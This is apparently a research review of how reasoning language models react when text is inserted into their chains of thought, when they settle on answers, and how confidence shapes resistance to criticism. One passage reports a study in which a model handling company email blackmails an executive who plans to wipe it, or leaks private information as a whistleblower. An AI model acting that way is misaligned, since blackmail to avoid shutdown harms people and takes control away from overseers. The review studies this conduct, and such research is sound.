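Misleading text did the most damage at the very start of the trace and much less a fifth of the way in, even though models mostly just restate the problem in their opening lines. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original trace and inserted the misleading text after it, average recovery rose above 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B, which stayed below 60%.

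Restating the question adds no information, since the question is still in the prompt, but Li and Goyal think it anchors the later reasoning. Without the restatement, the trace opens with a different problem, and continuing with that problem is consistent with what came before. The restatement puts the right problem first, which makes the abrupt change of subject easier to recognise as a digression.

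Li and Goyal tested helpful insertions on problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They gave the model the first 20% to 80% of a correct trace from a stronger model and let it finish. Only ten models had enough such problems to be included. None of the ten got more than 9.2% right on the maths problems they had in common.

As in Feedback Friction, this figure combines failures caused by resistance with failures caused by lack of ability. A model may reject the inserted steps, or it may accept them and fail at a later one. Later failures are probably common because the researchers chose problems that were too hard for the model. Li and Goyal also deliberately placed the helpful text before the model had written anything, because mistakes in its own reasoning might have anchored it to a wrong approach. The low score therefore can't show that a model's earlier reasoning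 overrode a correction.

Insertions that happened to contain the answer give clearer evidence of rejection. Li and Goyal report that models often failed to recognise the answer and turned to a wrong approach, but they don't say how often. When they chose problems separately for each model, 18.6% of the insertions contained the answer and the models got 26.7% of the problems right, but these averages don't show which insertions led to which results. A familiar style made no difference in at least one case, as Qwen3-1.7B was trained on Qwen3-235B's reasoning traces but gained no more from that model's help than from the other helpers'.

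### How much of the original reasoning survives

Other work on misleading text gives both better and worse results. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made smaller edits to the traces of nine open models. They usually changed or added a single step and kept everything before it. They tried a correct step from another model, a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated trace. They also paraphrased the whole trace up to that point. They used only problems that every model could solve, and counted a model as recovering if more than half of its eight continuations were right.

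Most models recovered almost every time, although early edits did more harm. In one trace, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model continued "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the equation in the question. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even when the researchers inserted five wrong steps, with some of the model's own reasoning between them.

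Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found much more damage. They inserted text at the start of the trace, before any of the model's own reasoning, and accuracy fell by as much as 92% of its original value. When asked whether a piece of reasoning addressed the given question, the larger models identified irrelevant text almost perfectly, but they still followed it when it appeared in their own traces. In 28 of 30 failures that the researchers read, the model carried on with the irrelevant problem. In 29 of the 30, it re-examined its work but only checked its steps on the wrong problem.

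All three studies included distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the whole gap. How much of the model's own reasoning remains probably matters. Von Recum and colleagues changed one step and left the rest largely intact, Li and Goyal often added a long digression, and Yang and colleagues removed all of the model's work. A short mistaken correction in sound reasoning is therefore less dangerous than these larger drops suggest. A short correct one may likewise have little effect on unsound reasoning.

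Von Recum and colleagues also measured doubt by counting sentences such as "let me check" in the 20 sentences after an edit. Doubt rose sharply after insertions and returned to normal within about five sentences. It rose even after a correct step from another model, though less than after a wrong one. In one such case the model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and then used the step. This kind of doubt makes the model check the text rather than automatically reject it.

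Paraphrasing instead reduced expressions of doubt. The paraphrase removed many of them, and the models continued in the more assertive style. About 15% of sentences in normal traces expressed doubt, compared with 8% after a paraphrase. Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit, even though it preserved the meaning.

A challenge inside the reasoning trace can help even if it doesn't identify an error. Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again" after text they had inserted into the trace. When that text was a wrong solution, or a full solution to a slightly altered question, the addition raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, though at best only to about half its level without the inserted text. An instruction in the prompt to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points. The two interventions differ in both position and timing, because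 the instruction came before the reasoning and the "But wait" came after the error.

In the study by von Recum and colleagues, adding "Wait" helped most after the opening of an unrelated trace, with gains of up to 20 points. It added less than one point after a wrong step, probably because the models already recovered from most such errors. After a correct step from another model, it changed the result by less than one point, so it did no measurable harm.

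Recovery takes extra computation. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made traces more than 200% longer on average, although two models account for much of that increase. Inserting a wrong step made most models write 9% to 32% more. An operator who looks only at final answers would miss this extra computation.

### Changing the next step without changing the decision

In maths, a correction that sends the model down a different route may also change the answer, but when several routes lead to the same decision, it may not. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) used a fictional scenario in which a model handling a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. In some traces, the model blackmails him. In a related scenario, the model may act as a whistleblower and expose private information to others.

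The researchers inserted short sentences that might deter the model, such as "But is that ethical?" or "Actually, I'm not sure about this." They took the sentences from four sources. A judge model compared the text just before and just after each insertion to see whether the plan had changed. The researchers separately measured the effect on the final decision.

| Source of the sentence | Plan changed at once (blackmail) | Plan changed at once (whistleblowing) | Effect on the final decision |
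|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 64.7% | 78.5% | Close to zero |
| Another model's trace | 64.2% | 70.5% | Close to zero |
| The same model, in another context | 62.0% | 77.8% | Close to zero |
| The same model, sampled at that point | 67.4% | 87.4% | Much larger, up to a 100% reduction in some cases |

For the last row, the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. These sentences had only a slightly larger immediate effect than the handwritten ones, but a much larger effect on what the model ultimately did.

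In one example, the model was considering the executive's passcode when the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" It then considered telling colleagues about his behaviour so that they would remove him. The judge correctly counted this as a change of plan, but the model was still looking for a way to use the affair. In other cases the model ignored the inserted sentence or soon returned to its earlier line of reasoning.

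The effect of an inserted sentence seems to depend more on how well it fits the surrounding reasoning than on who wrote it. In the third row of the table, sentences the same model had written in another context were just as weak as handwritten ones. A sentence generated on the spot can also refer to details of the situation, so it may make a stronger case than a general expression of doubt. Most of the handwritten insertions were close to empty challenges, and the experiment doesn't show how well a reasoned rebuttal would have worked.

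Longer passages can have a lasting effect. Macar and colleagues also gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. They selected reasoning traces that followed the hint without mentioning it, then moved the opening sentences of each trace to a copy of the question with no hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Each step slightly favoured the wrong option but looked ordinary enough that the model didn't immediately reverse it.

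### Making a model follow a hint

*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) inserted hints into a model's reasoning to produce correct solutions for training a smaller model. The solver, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, attempted olympiad and AIME problems while a tutor model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared its progress with a reference solution. When an attempt failed, the software cut the trace back to its last useful paragraph, added a hint from the tutor and let the solver continue. If the solver remained stuck, the hints became stronger, ranging from naming only the next goal to carrying out the step that the solver could not do.

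In early runs the solver often ended its reasoning immediately after a hint. In other cases it opened the next paragraph with a word such as "Wait" or "But", discarded the hint and returned to its own approach. Mahdavi and colleagues responded with three measures:

- The tutor rewrote each hint in the solver's own style, using phrases from the solver's earlier reasoning, so that it read like the solver's next thought.
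- Each hint began by noting that the reasoning was unfinished and proposed something to verify. Most hints then asked two to five specific questions.
- For the next 200 tokens, the software prevented the solver from ending its reasoning or using words such as "Wait" and "But". It had to work with the hint before it could reject it.

The second purpose of restyling was to keep the finished solutions from switching between two voices, since the smaller model would have learned from the switching.

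Of 2,500 problems, the solver completed 768 without help and another 1,362 with at least one hint, or about 79% of those it had failed on the first attempt. It would have solved some of these without hints, because it also got repeated fresh starts. On the remaining 370 problems, the solver ignored or contradicted every hint until the attempts ran out, including hints that did the difficult step for it.

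The method also avoids much of the conflict between a correction and the model's own reasoning, because the software deletes the failed passage before it adds the hint. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues left the model's earlier attempts in place, which may be one reason their full solutions met so much doubt. Removing an error may work better than leaving it in place and arguing against it.

Blocking "Wait" and "But" would probably make it harder for a model to reject a wrong hint, since von Recum and colleagues found that expressions of doubt help models recover from bad insertions. Mahdavi and colleagues could accept this risk because their tutor worked from a reference solution, but the risk is greater when the critic might be mistaken.

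### Do models notice that someone else wrote the text?

Models probably don't reject insertions because they suspect tampering, so a better disguise is unlikely to solve the problem. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open models could tell when someone had edited their traces. They edited half of the traces and warned the models that this might have happened. Accuracy was usually only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not by a statistically significant margin, even when the researchers deleted the second half of a trace or replaced the whole trace with another model's. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance.

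The models were better at finding text that was out of place. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they located it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. For a paraphrased or deleted step, the success rate fell to the low single digits. They detected changes to other models' traces about as well as changes to their own, which suggests that they detect abnormal reasoning and have no special ability to recognise their own writing. A well-written correction on the right topic would therefore be hard for them to detect.

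Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured whether models notice inserted reasoning and whether they reject it. They used harmless questions of taste, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept only those on which the model always gave the same answer. They then inserted the beginning of a line of reasoning that favoured the other option, and counted the model as resisting if it didn't choose that option. Afterwards they asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text.

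Claude Opus 4.5 resisted the inserted reasoning in 48.6% of cases and never raised a false alarm about its own text. The published figures imply roughly this breakdown:

| | Resisted the insertion | Followed the insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Said that someone had inserted text | 24% | 11% |
| Said that the text was its own | 25% | 40% |

(For Claude, whose real traces outsiders can't edit, the researchers put imitation thinking in the visible reply.)

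In about half of the cases where the model resisted, it gave no sign of having noticed anything. Opus 4.5 resisted in roughly two thirds of the cases where it reported tampering, compared with four in ten of the others. But the researchers asked about tampering after the model had finished its reply. A model that saw an argument for blockbusters followed by a choice of indie games in its own text could have inferred from the reversal that someone had interfered. Across all the models and types of insertion, noticing and resisting were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. How often Opus 4.5 noticed also depended on how the researchers asked, and with the most helpful prompt it detected 95% of the edits to its thinking.

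Wang and colleagues found that models' resistance to inserted text depended more on what the text argued for than on its style. When another model rewrote the text in its own style, Claude models became more likely to identify it as foreign, but overall resistance hardly changed. When the text argued against a model's usual preference, resistance rose sharply in all eight models.

These were questions of taste, where a model has a settled preference but no calculation to check, so the result may not carry over to maths. Still, it complicates the case for restyling hints. Mahdavi and colleagues didn't test their three measures separately, so some of the improvement may have come from the questions in the hints and the ban on "Wait" and "But", which made the solver work through the hint regardless of who seemed to have written it.

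## Does it matter how far the reasoning has gone?

A reasoning model often settles on its answer well before it stops writing. If corrections after that point are useless, the timing of a critique matters as much as its content. Researchers have measured when models settle on an answer and how they respond to new information partway through their reasoning, but mostly in separate experiments.

### How to find the commitment point

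The commitment point is the step in a reasoning trace after which the model's answer no longer changes. Researchers find it with a method called forced answering. They cut a finished trace after each step, usually a sentence. At each cut they close the thinking, add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record the model's answer. The commitment point is the earliest cut where the forced answer and all later ones match the final answer.

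The table shows how this might look for 17 notebooks at 24 dollars each. The probabilities are invented, and each row leaves out the probability of other answers.

| Step | Text | 408 | 398 | 240 | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Split 17 into 10 and 7 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 408 |
| 2 | 24 × 10 = 240 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 240 |
| 3 | 24 × 7 = 158 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 398 |
| 4 | Wait, 24 × 7 is 168 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 408 |
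| 5 | 240 + 168 = 408 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 408 |
| 6 | Check: 340 + 68 = 408 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 408 |

The commitment point is step 4, where the model corrects its own mistake. Steps 5 and 6 finish and check the sum without changing the answer. If the model had missed the mistake, it would have committed to 398, since a model can commit just as easily to a wrong answer.

Researchers define commitment in different ways. *Drop the Act* (2026) places it at the first step where the forced answer is correct, which in the table is step 1, before the model has done any arithmetic. Other researchers place it at the last change of answer or at the largest rise in the probability of the leading answer, and both are at step 4.

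A forced answer can also misrepresent the state of the reasoning. At step 2 the model has worked out only part of the sum, so it gives that part as its answer. *Drop the Act* describes a real case in which a model would answer 1,200, an intermediate quantity in the problem, if it were stopped after one step.

### Where answers settle

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used forced answering on GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. They tested the models on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA and a set of logic puzzles. They defined the point of commitment as the largest rise in confidence, and found that a single sentence often took a model from no clear answer to its final one. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

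The point at which a model settled on an answer depended mainly on the model. Gemma often settled after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Both then kept writing, often with phrases that suggested doubt or rechecking, while their confidence in the answer stayed high. Earlier in its reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes favoured a different answer, with an average probability of 0.69, and later dropped it without outside help.

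In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the type of question mattered a great deal. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and on GPQA, which requires several steps of reasoning. Besides forcing answers, they trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from a model's internal activity. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the unfinished trace and judge, from the text alone, whether it had reached an answer.

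On MMLU, the probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, long before Gemini could find it in the text. On GPQA, all three methods started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy changed over the trace, where a difference of zero means that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so this model settled on its answers early to some extent even on the hard questions.

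Whether a question is easy depends on the model's knowledge. On the same MMLU questions, the probe for the full DeepSeek-R1 was accurate almost immediately, while the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

Scalena and colleagues concluded that the choice of model mattered more than the difficulty of the task. The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because Scalena and colleagues discarded every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. That removed many of the recall questions on which Boppana and colleagues saw answers settle earliest.

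Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, looked for the last change of answer. Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries, and it wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. The results varied widely by task:

| Task | Answer never changed (Qwen3-4B) | Answer never changed (GPT-OSS-20B) | Reasoning after the last change (Qwen3-4B) | Reasoning after the last change (GPT-OSS-20B) |
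|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 63.6% | 43.1% | 46.3% |
| Numerical answer | 23.5% | 14.6% | 51.8% | 51.9% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 97.3% | 44.7% | 29.4% |
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 96.1% | 56.6% | 54.8% |

(These figures ignore changes that lasted only a few steps. The last two columns can cover only traces with at least one change, since a trace without any would count as 100%.)

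The models almost always chose the same tool before and after reasoning, but their numerical answers usually changed. On three harder benchmarks, including AIME 2026, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning still came after the answer last changed.

A critic is most useful when the model is heading for a wrong answer, and it may settle on wrong answers later than the averages suggest. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracked the wrong answers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons about pictures, at five points in each reasoning trace. The model had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint in 33.8% of cases. In the rest, an objection at the midpoint would have come before the model settled.

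### A study that found late commitment

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that models usually reached stable commitment near the end of a trace. The study used 77 additions of four-digit or six-digit numbers and three versions of Olmo-3-7B, saved after successive stages of training. Each version wrote its own traces and also gave forced answers from the traces of the other two. Dalton counted a model as committed once its forced answer was correct and stayed correct at every later point.

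By halfway through the trace, at most 18.8% of cases were committed in any combination of writer, reader and problem length. The maximum rose to 44.4% by 80% of the way through, and the figures ranged from 40.0% to 84.4% at the end. The models could often give the right answer before any reasoning, but their accuracy then fell sharply, stayed low or unstable for much of the trace, and recovered near the end. The invented notebook trace has a similar dip, going from 408 to 240 to 398 and back to 408.

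The task probably explains much of this. Written addition produces one digit at a time, and the total is wrong if any digit is wrong. A model interrupted halfway has partial results, which can lead it to give a different total from one it could have given at the start. An MMLU question has only four possible answers, and reasoning about them doesn't usually produce new ones.

The results also differ because the studies define commitment differently. Dalton required a correct answer, so a model that settled early on a wrong total counted as never committed. One late wrong answer also cancelled an earlier run of right ones, whereas Datta and colleagues could smooth out brief changes. Under the definition in *Drop the Act*, many of Dalton's cases would have counted as committed at the outset. Scalena and colleagues excluded such cases because the model didn't need to reason to get the answer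 right.

Dalton argues that a probe's ability to predict an answer doesn't show that the model has settled on it. This is a fair objection to relying on probes alone, but it doesn't overturn the MMLU result, because Boppana and colleagues also found early settling with forced answers. The most plausible reading is that models settle early when they can recall or recognise the answer, and later when they have to build it from parts.

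### Interrupting a model while it reasons

None of these experiments gave the model anything new to consider. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, did so. They stopped traces at points from 10% to 90% of their full length and tried three kinds of interruption:

- A hard interrupt ended the thinking and required an answer.
- A soft interrupt asked the model to hurry but let it continue thinking.
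- An update gave the model new information about the task.

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2 on problems ranging from school maths to AIME, and on programming tasks.

Models generally did better the later a hard interrupt came. On AIME and programming tasks, early interrupts sometimes led to answers ten times the usual length because the models kept reasoning in the answer itself, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage. In programming tasks, this reasoning often appeared as code comments. In one maths example, Qwen3-1.7B first answered 12, then explained its working and corrected the answer to 24. Researchers who recorded only the first forced answer would have missed the correction.

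Soft interrupts, which ask the model to hurry, did little harm on easy problems. On harder ones, models sometimes stopped thinking almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, a failure that the researchers call panic and that reduced accuracy by up to 30%. Pressure to finish did more damage when much of the work remained. GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5% of AIME attempts when the request came 30% of the way through its reasoning, compared with 4.6% when it came at 90%.

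Timing had the opposite effect for updates, which generally led to worse results the later they came. Wu and colleagues altered the conditions of a problem, let the model begin, and then sent a message restoring the original conditions. In one problem, the update changed the two equal sides of a triangle from 10 units to 8. The model needed the update to get the right answer and had been instructed to expect such messages. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when updates came late.

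At the 30% point, about 80% of the errors after updates came from what the researchers call self-doubt, a slightly misleading name because the model mainly doubts the update. In one programming task, the update changed a range of scores from 0–y to 1–y. The model repeated the correction, cited the different range in the original problem, and kept switching between the two. In other cases, models continued their original approach without using the new information. GPT-5 classified the errors, and its labels matched human labels in 88% of a sample of 50. Self-doubt was more common in maths than in programming, and GPT-OSS-20B showed little of it.

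The researchers then added a short passage after the update, written as the model's own thought, stating that the model had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the problem on the two easier maths benchmarks. The passage contained no mathematics, so the models must already have been able to use the update but had failed to rely on it. Rewording the passage made no significant difference. The passage helped less on AIME and programming tasks, so trust was only part of the difficulty there. Ability also matters, since Qwen3-1.7B lost up to 75% of its original accuracy after updates, even on the easier benchmarks.

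Late updates didn't always cause large losses. With the added passage, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on programming tasks stayed about the same wherever the update came, and it never used more than 110% of its original reasoning. For most models and tasks, continuing after an update took fewer tokens than starting again.

Unlike a critique, an update changes the problem, so a model can accept that the triangle's sides are now 8 units long without rejecting its earlier reasoning about sides of 10. It might be more resistant to a critique that identifies a mistake in the reasoning itself. The experiments also cover only single questions, not long tasks in which a user redirects an agent that has already taken actions.

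### Can a settled answer still change?

Forced-answer studies observe traces that contain no criticism, so they show when a model's answer stops changing on its own, but not how it would respond to an objection. Even if a model commits to an answer a quarter of the way through its trace, we can't conclude from these studies that criticism at the halfway mark would come too late.

Criticism of a finished answer always comes after the commitment point, but models still correct many errors in response, and they also abandon right answers. They do this in a new turn, where they can reason from the start, so these cases don't show what happens within a single trace.

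The interruption experiments provide some evidence, because they share a model and a benchmark with *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found that GPT-OSS-20B usually settled on an answer between 43% and 68% of the way through its traces. Wu and colleagues sent the model updates as late as the 90% point, and on MATH-500 the added passage removed the losses. Many of those updates probably reached the model after it had settled on an answer to the altered problem, yet it still switched to a new one. The comparison is indirect, since the two teams used different versions of the problems and neither measured both when the model settled and how it responded to an update in the same trace.

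Scalena and colleagues also tested how much the text on each side of the commitment point affects the answer. They took GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME 2025 and shifted some of the numbers up or down by 1 to 5. When they changed half the numbers before the commitment point and removed everything after it, only 27% of the answers stayed the same. When they kept the whole trace and changed half the numbers after that point, 72% stayed the same. Later text matters less, but changing it still altered more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because removing the later text left the model no chance to correct the altered numbers.

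Irrelevant text has less effect than a wrong number in a calculation. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity to estimate when it had settled on an answer, then replaced text after that point with irrelevant text. Accuracy was essentially unchanged. Irrelevant text gives a model no reason to prefer another answer, whereas a wrong number may point to one.

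*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) distinguishes whether a model forms an answer early from whether that answer can still be overridden. Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually didn't need it. But on a task called Anachronisms, replacing the reasoning with an incorrect version changed more than half of the answers for every model, even though reasoning helped least on that task. Contrary text can therefore still change an answer that a model forms without reasoning.

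These experiments mostly show models abandoning settled answers in response to bad text, which doesn't prove that a good correction would work equally well. There is also some reason to expect models to become more resistant as the trace gets longer. They had the most trouble using late updates, and misleading insertions did the most damage at the start, before the model had written anything. Both results could be due to the amount of earlier text rather than the model's commitment to an answer.

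Nobody can be certain of the commitment point until the trace is finished. In one example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was answering a question about Python 3 but reasoned as though it were about Python 2. The probe put 90% probability on the wrong option, and an observer at step 37 would reasonably have judged the answer settled. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions and corrected itself.

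*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) tests these questions separately in diffusion language models, which fill in blanks across a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. It compares runs that start from the same state just before new evidence arrives. Reasoning the model had already written helped keep the decision from changing, and when the researchers reopened that reasoning, the new evidence determined the decision. This fits the earlier suggestion that deleting a mistaken passage may work better than arguing against it, though ordinary language models may behave differently.

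A similar experiment on an ordinary reasoning model would connect commitment to criticism:

1. Let the model finish its traces and use forced answers to find each commitment point, including for traces that end on wrong answers.
2. Return to each saved trace and insert a message at several points before and after commitment. Use a correct rebuttal, an equally detailed mistaken one, and neutral text of the same length.
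3. Let the model continue freely from each insertion many times and record its final answers.

The effect of a correct rebuttal at step t would then be

P(right answer | correct rebuttal at t) − P(right answer | neutral text at t)

Subtracting the success rate without the rebuttal matters because a model that hasn't settled on an answer may correct itself anyway. In the notebook trace, a critic who objects after step 3 would otherwise get credit for a repair the model was about to make. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model ends up right 90% of the time with the rebuttal and 80% without it, a gain of 10 points. In another trace, the model has already settled on 398, and the figures are 60% and 5%, a gain of 55 points. Criticism could therefore help more after the model has committed to a wrong answer than before, even if the model finds it harder to accept.

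Researchers would also need to compare settled and unsettled traces of the same length, because commitment and length usually increase together. If rebuttals were less effective in the settled traces, commitment itself would be making the model harder to correct. If only length made a difference, the accumulated text would be the more likely cause. Giving the same rebuttal at the start of a fresh attempt would show whether the model could use it at all.

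## Does a confident model listen less?

A solver that is sure of its answer should be less likely to change it, provided its confidence matches its accuracy. An objection from the careless critic in the first section multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.375. After that objection, a solver that was 95% sure should be 88% sure and keep its answer, while one that was 60% sure should be 36% sure and look for another. But if the first solver is right only 60% of the time when it is 95% sure, it will keep many wrong answers.

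A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Even a calibrated solver should become less confident when a good critic objects, because such a critic objects more often to wrong answers than to right ones. With the careful critic from the same example, a solver that was rightly 80% sure should become only 20% sure after an objection. Resistance to criticism is therefore reasonable if the solver's confidence is still calibrated afterwards, and biased otherwise.

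### Three ways to measure confidence

Answer probability comes directly from the model's next-token predictions. If a question has options a and b, researchers can read the probability of each letter at the point where the model answers. These probabilities are often too extreme, so researchers may use a separate set of questions to rescale them to match the model's accuracy. For longer answers, they usually take the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that an answer doesn't score low just for being long.

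Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of an answer varies over repeated attempts. Researchers draw many samples, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of group i. Suppose a solver prices the notebooks 50 times and writes "408" 30 times, "408 dollars" 15 times and "398" 5 times. Counted as three different answers, these give an entropy of 0.90. Since the first two mean the same, the real groups are 45 and 5, and the entropy is 0.33. A solver that gave the same answer every time would score zero.

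Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. The model generates this number like any other text, and it need not match the other two measures, average token probability and consistency across repeated attempts. Those two can also disagree. For example, a model may write a long derivation in very predictable language, which gives it a high average token probability, but reach a different answer on each attempt.

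Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, recorded four signals in the same conversations. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions and then received one of four follow-up messages. Besides stated confidence and average token probability, Tran measured P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. The fourth signal was a probe that Tran trained to separate right from wrong first answers by the model's internal activity, then left unchanged. The table shows the average change in each signal, on a scale from 0 to 1:

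| Follow-up message | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees with the answer | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user only asked again, the model's stated confidence fell while token probability rose. Tran attributes the rise to repetition, since a model can easily predict text it has just written. Researchers could therefore report opposite effects on confidence from the same conversation, depending on which measure they used.

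The signals also differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. A common score for this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the scores before and after an objection that proposed a wrong answer:

| Signal | Before the objection | After the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.73 |
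| Token probability | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Token probability predicted accuracy well until the user objected. After the objection, stated confidence became more informative but was still far too low, averaging 0.10 when 44% of the answers were right.

The probe's score rose on wrong answers that the model kept when the user asked again, so the probe seems to track whether the model sticks with an answer more than whether the answer is true. On questions left out of the probe's training, this held clearly for Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama-3-8B, but not for four other models. The exact pattern of changes in the first table is specific to Qwen2.5-7B. On the other models that Tran checked, the signals still disagreed, but in different ways.

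### Why Feedback Friction changed its conclusion

How confidence is measured matters for Feedback Friction, which found that solvers kept making errors despite feedback based on the right answer. In the abstract of the first version, Jiang and colleagues said they had ruled out overconfidence as a cause. In the abstract published by NeurIPS in 2025, they instead report that confidence, measured by semantic entropy, predicts resistance to feedback.

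The first analysis measured confidence as the average token probability of the solver's initial answer. This measure predicted initial accuracy well but was a poor predictor of which solvers would benefit from feedback. On GPQA, the gains were largest at moderate confidence. On MMLU and MMLU Pro they were fairly flat across confidence levels, and on TriviaQA they varied without a pattern. Confidence scores on GPQA covered a narrow range, from about 0.91 to 0.99. Solvers wrote out their reasoning on that task, so the average probably reflects predictable wording more than uncertainty about the conclusion.

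For the later analysis, Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers for each question and grouped them by final answer to calculate semantic entropy. They also measured improvement as a share of the errors available to fix:

improvement rate = (final accuracy − initial accuracy) / (1 − initial accuracy)

This matters because confident answers usually start out more accurate. If accuracy rises from 90% to 95% on one group of questions and from 20% to 60% on another, the gains are 5 and 40 points, but the solver has fixed half of its errors in both groups. With the new measures, the improvement rate was near zero where entropy was low and rose to between 0.4 and 0.8 where it was high.

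The new result is weaker evidence than the abstract suggests, because the team also changed when it measured confidence. The old measure came from the initial answer, before any feedback, while the 50 samples came from a prompt that already contained the feedback. If a solver gives the same wrong answer in nearly all 50 samples after reading a correction, its low entropy already reflects resistance, so the link between low entropy and little improvement is unsurprising. To find out whether prior confidence causes resistance, researchers would need to measure semantic entropy before the solver sees the feedback.

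The critic in this study objected only to wrong answers, so high confidence did not justify resisting it. The solvers had no access to that information, so some of their resistance may have been reasonable.

### When a model sees its own earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured confidence before the criticism and then compared the response with a Bayesian standard. Their main solver was Gemma 3 12B, which answered directly without a reasoning trace. Each trial had four steps:

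1. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers recorded its choice and the probability of each option.
2. A second prompt repeated the question and either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".
3. The prompt said that another language model had answered the question, and gave that model's accuracy as a figure between 50% and 100%. The adviser's answer matched the first answer, contradicted it, or appeared as "xx".
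4. The model made its final choice.

The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy. They tested 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of visibility, advice and accuracy. Hiding the first answer let them measure how confident the model had been without leaving it any memory of its choice, which is impossible with people.

The model changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the model changed its answer in 85.0% of trials with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. When the first answer was visible and the model received no advice, it never changed its answer.

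Some of this gap could be harmless. The model's answers varied randomly between attempts, and seeing the earlier answer may just have made it consistent. But a visible answer also raised the model's confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it added no information the model didn't already have. When the answer was hidden and the model received no advice, its final confidence matched the Bayesian standard almost exactly. Kumaran and colleagues call the effect choice-supportive bias, the psychological term for favouring an option because one has chosen it.

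They checked three other explanations. To test whether the model was just copying, they gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes displayed a wrong answer as its own. It changed these wrong answers 74.5% of the time but its real answers only 8.8%, so it was still reading the question. To test whether text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training, they invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. The model still changed its answer about half as often when its own answer was visible (17.2% against 33.2%).

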